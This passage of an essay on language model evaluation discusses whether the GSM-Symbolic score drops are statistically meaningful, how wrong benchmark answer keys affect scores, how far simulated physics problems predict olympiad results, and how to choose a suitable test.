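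Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that chance could explain most of these drops. Because there were only 100 original problems, Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88% on them has a 95% interval of about 80% to 93%, which includes its 82.1% on the new versions. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. The combined results for all 25 were weak evidence of a general decline. The drop from adding irrelevant clauses, however, was significant for every model.

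Some of the largest score changes may not be real. Mirzadeh and colleagues report the same score on the new problems, 25.6%, for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although the two scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version also share a score. The matching scores are probably copying errors, which would account for both the largest drop (Gemma-7b's 24 points) and the largest gain (Llama3-8b's 14).

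The new versions also tend to contain larger numbers. In the paper's example template, the total number of toys is between 100 and 500, compared with 62 in the original problem. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models make addition mistakes. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by 4.5 points, close to its overall drop of 5.9, but would lower Llama3-8b-instruct's by only 0.8. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote out, and 98.9% were right on GSM8K compared with 98.3% on the new versions. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the model's score fell by 8.

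*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the open models, using an analysis that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models' scores differed significantly between the originals and the new versions. Gemma-7b, which scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the new versions, was not among them. After adjusting for the larger numbers in the new versions, four of the eight differences were no longer significant.

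The causes also differed from model to model. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. Larger numbers had little or no effect on Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, and Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation for their drops than reliance on learned patterns. So the original hypothesis may be right for a few models, but the drops do not support it for language models in general.

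Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. In their view, a pupil who understands a problem should solve it whatever the names in it, so almost any variation in a model's results counts against it. This is a reasonable standard for reliability, and only a test with many versions of each problem can measure it. But inconsistency alone does not show that a model is copying, because a model that solves nine versions out of ten may just be making slips, as people do.

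Later models perform much better on altered problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. The stronger models handled most changes of wording and format, and only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the text included irrelevant context.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the irrelevant-clause test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Accuracy dropped about as much as in 2024. But GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses to be irrelevant, and on those problems accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, which could be chance. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers",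 which plausibly changes the score.

This result does not mean that the original clauses were ambiguous, since the 2024 models got the kiwi problem wrong even though a small kiwi is clearly still a kiwi. The auditor was itself a model, so it may have favored clauses that models can easily ignore. GPT-5.5 judged 12% of the clauses irrelevant and a second model judged 36% irrelevant, but accuracy did not fall significantly on either selection. Current models can therefore probably ignore a plainly irrelevant clause in grade-school arithmetic, but this is much easier than the tasks on which hard negatives and faulty tools still mislead them.

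### Human-written tests and their answer keys

A medical exam question tests knowledge and judgment that no one has formalized in a problem generator, and its wording does not come from a generator's author. People can also take the same exam, so their scores can be compared with the model's. But published questions can end up in training data, as those in MATH-500 apparently did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the answer key can be wrong.

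*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts invalid questions into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading problems. Problem generators have similar faults. Many of the wrong answer keys in GSM8K come from treating percentage changes as linear. For example, a $100 phone that loses 10% of its value each year is worth $81 after two years, but a key with this error would give $80.

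Audits of widely used tests typically find that a few percent of the items are faulty. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, cites estimated error rates of at least 3.3% on average across ten standard test sets and 6.49% for MMLU. Its own audit of 15 Arabic test sets removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% for a test of cultural knowledge to 18.2% for a medical test. Translated tests are especially prone to errors because translation can change which answer is correct.

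Error rates like these matter most when scores are high. If 5% of the keys are wrong and a model never matches a wrong key, it can score at most 95%. If it scores 93%, it has lost five points to wrong keys and only two to its own mistakes.

Correcting the keys does not always change which model ranks first. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of 612 medical questions, most of which had either split the four leading models or been missed by all twelve models in the study. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, upheld 125 of the 136 objections. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that one of two previously tied DeepSeek models moved 0.3 points ahead of the other.

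In other cases, the order did change. *Jais 3* reports that accounting for errors can affect model rankings in the worst-affected MMLU subjects. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database questions in which corrections changed the ranking of methods. Such changes are likely with database questions, given how many errors Zhu and Kang found in BIRD. A few errors spread evenly across a test lower all scores by a similar amount, but many errors of one kind can favor models that make the same mistake as the annotator.

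Statistics can help auditors decide which benchmark items to check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) adapts a method from educational testing that estimates each test taker's ability together with each question's properties. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. The flagged items can also help reveal contamination, because a model that agrees with wrong answer keys unusually often may have trained on them.

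Corrections can introduce new errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared its corrections for a mathematics part of MMLU with those from an earlier expert audit. The two agreed on 99 of the 100 shared questions. On the other one, an expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Whether computed scores predict natural ones

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared models' scores on the simulated mechanics questions with the same models' scores on the 77 olympiad problems. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.79. They propose the simulator as a cheap way to compare models and find the topics, such as pulleys or collisions, where a model is weak.

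That is a strong correlation, but better models tend to do better on almost any test, so a correlation across models of very different ability does not show that the simulator could distinguish between two similar ones. A model's simulated score also gives little indication of its actual score on natural problems. Before any training on the simulator, Qwen3-30B solved 14.8% of the simulated numeric questions and 35.6% of the olympiad problems.

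Training on the simulator weakens the link between simulated and olympiad scores. Across the five models in the main experiment, the rank correlation is 0.90 both before and after training, but it falls to 0.75 when the trained and untrained versions are ranked together, because training raises simulated scores more than olympiad scores. For example, the trained Qwen2.5-7B beat the untrained Qwen3-30B on the simulated questions, 16.3% to 14.8%, but solved less than half as many olympiad problems. Supervised fine-tuning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's simulated score from 14.0% to 16.0% but lowered its olympiad score.

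GSM-Symbolic reports a similar result within a single generator. After fine-tuning on 10,000 problems with one added clause, from templates that were not in the test, Phi-3.5 got slightly better at new problems with one added clause but worse at problems with two.

A problem with new numbers can still be of a kind that a model has learned to solve. Apple published the GSM-Symbolic templates, so a developer can train a model on thousands of versions, and the model can then do well on versions that no one has seen. A model can also learn to solve a kind of problem without seeing the template, which may be why random rewards improved OLMo-2's accuracy on the new word problems that Mao and colleagues generated.

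Mao and colleagues also show that models with the same score can differ greatly in how much they improve with further training. Two saved versions of an OLMo model both solved 3.5% of the generated arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

### What a low score can mean

Sileo and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with about 300 billion parameters, on the 50 Reasoning Core tasks without training it on them. Even at high reasoning effort, it scored below 0.75 out of 1 on 18 tasks and below 0.90 on 32. A low score could mean that the task is hard, that it is broken, or that the model gave correct answers in the wrong form.

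On the 18 tasks where Flash scored at least 0.90 at high effort, it averaged only 0.61 without extended reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about five times as large, averaged 0.62 in the same mode. More reasoning would not help with a contradictory puzzle, so these tasks are probably sound and just require many steps. Selecting tasks by their high-effort score exaggerates the benefit of effort, but Sileo and colleagues found that effort also helped more consistently than model size across the whole collection.

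If the score stays low at high effort, the tester has to read the responses. Sileo and colleagues capped each response at 8,192 tokens, so a model could have run out of space during a long search and scored zero on a problem it could solve. Raising the cap would show how often that happened. A correct plan or formula that the scorer cannot parse is a format problem, to be fixed with a better scorer or clearer instructions.

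When strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, there is good reason to suspect the key, but their agreement does not prove it wrong. In the medical audit, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same rejected answer to 94 of the questions that all of them missed. The objection to the key was valid for only 59 of these.

### Choosing a test

The right test depends on what the tester wants to find out.

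| Question | Suitable test | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| How many steps can the model handle? | Computed problems of increasing length | Whether responses hit the token limit |
| Does it solve every version of a problem? | Many computed versions of each template | Whether some versions have harder arithmetic |
| Has it memorized a published test? | The original problems alongside new versions | Whether the numbers have the same range |
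| Did training on a generator teach anything general? | Human-written problems, or a very different generator | Answer format and contamination |
| Which model is better at medical questions? | Recent human-written questions | The answer key, and whether the gap exceeds chance |
| Can it deal with vague requests? | Real requests, with people judging the responses | Whether the judges agree |

People can avoid contamination in a human-written test by writing new problems and keeping them private. GSM1K, a private set of problems in the style of GSM8K, uses this approach to detect models that have overfitted to GSM8K. But outsiders cannot audit a private answer key, just as they could not check the clauses in GSM-NoOp. The developer of a computed test can publish the generator for inspection and keep only the random seed secret, although anyone can then train on the generator's templates.
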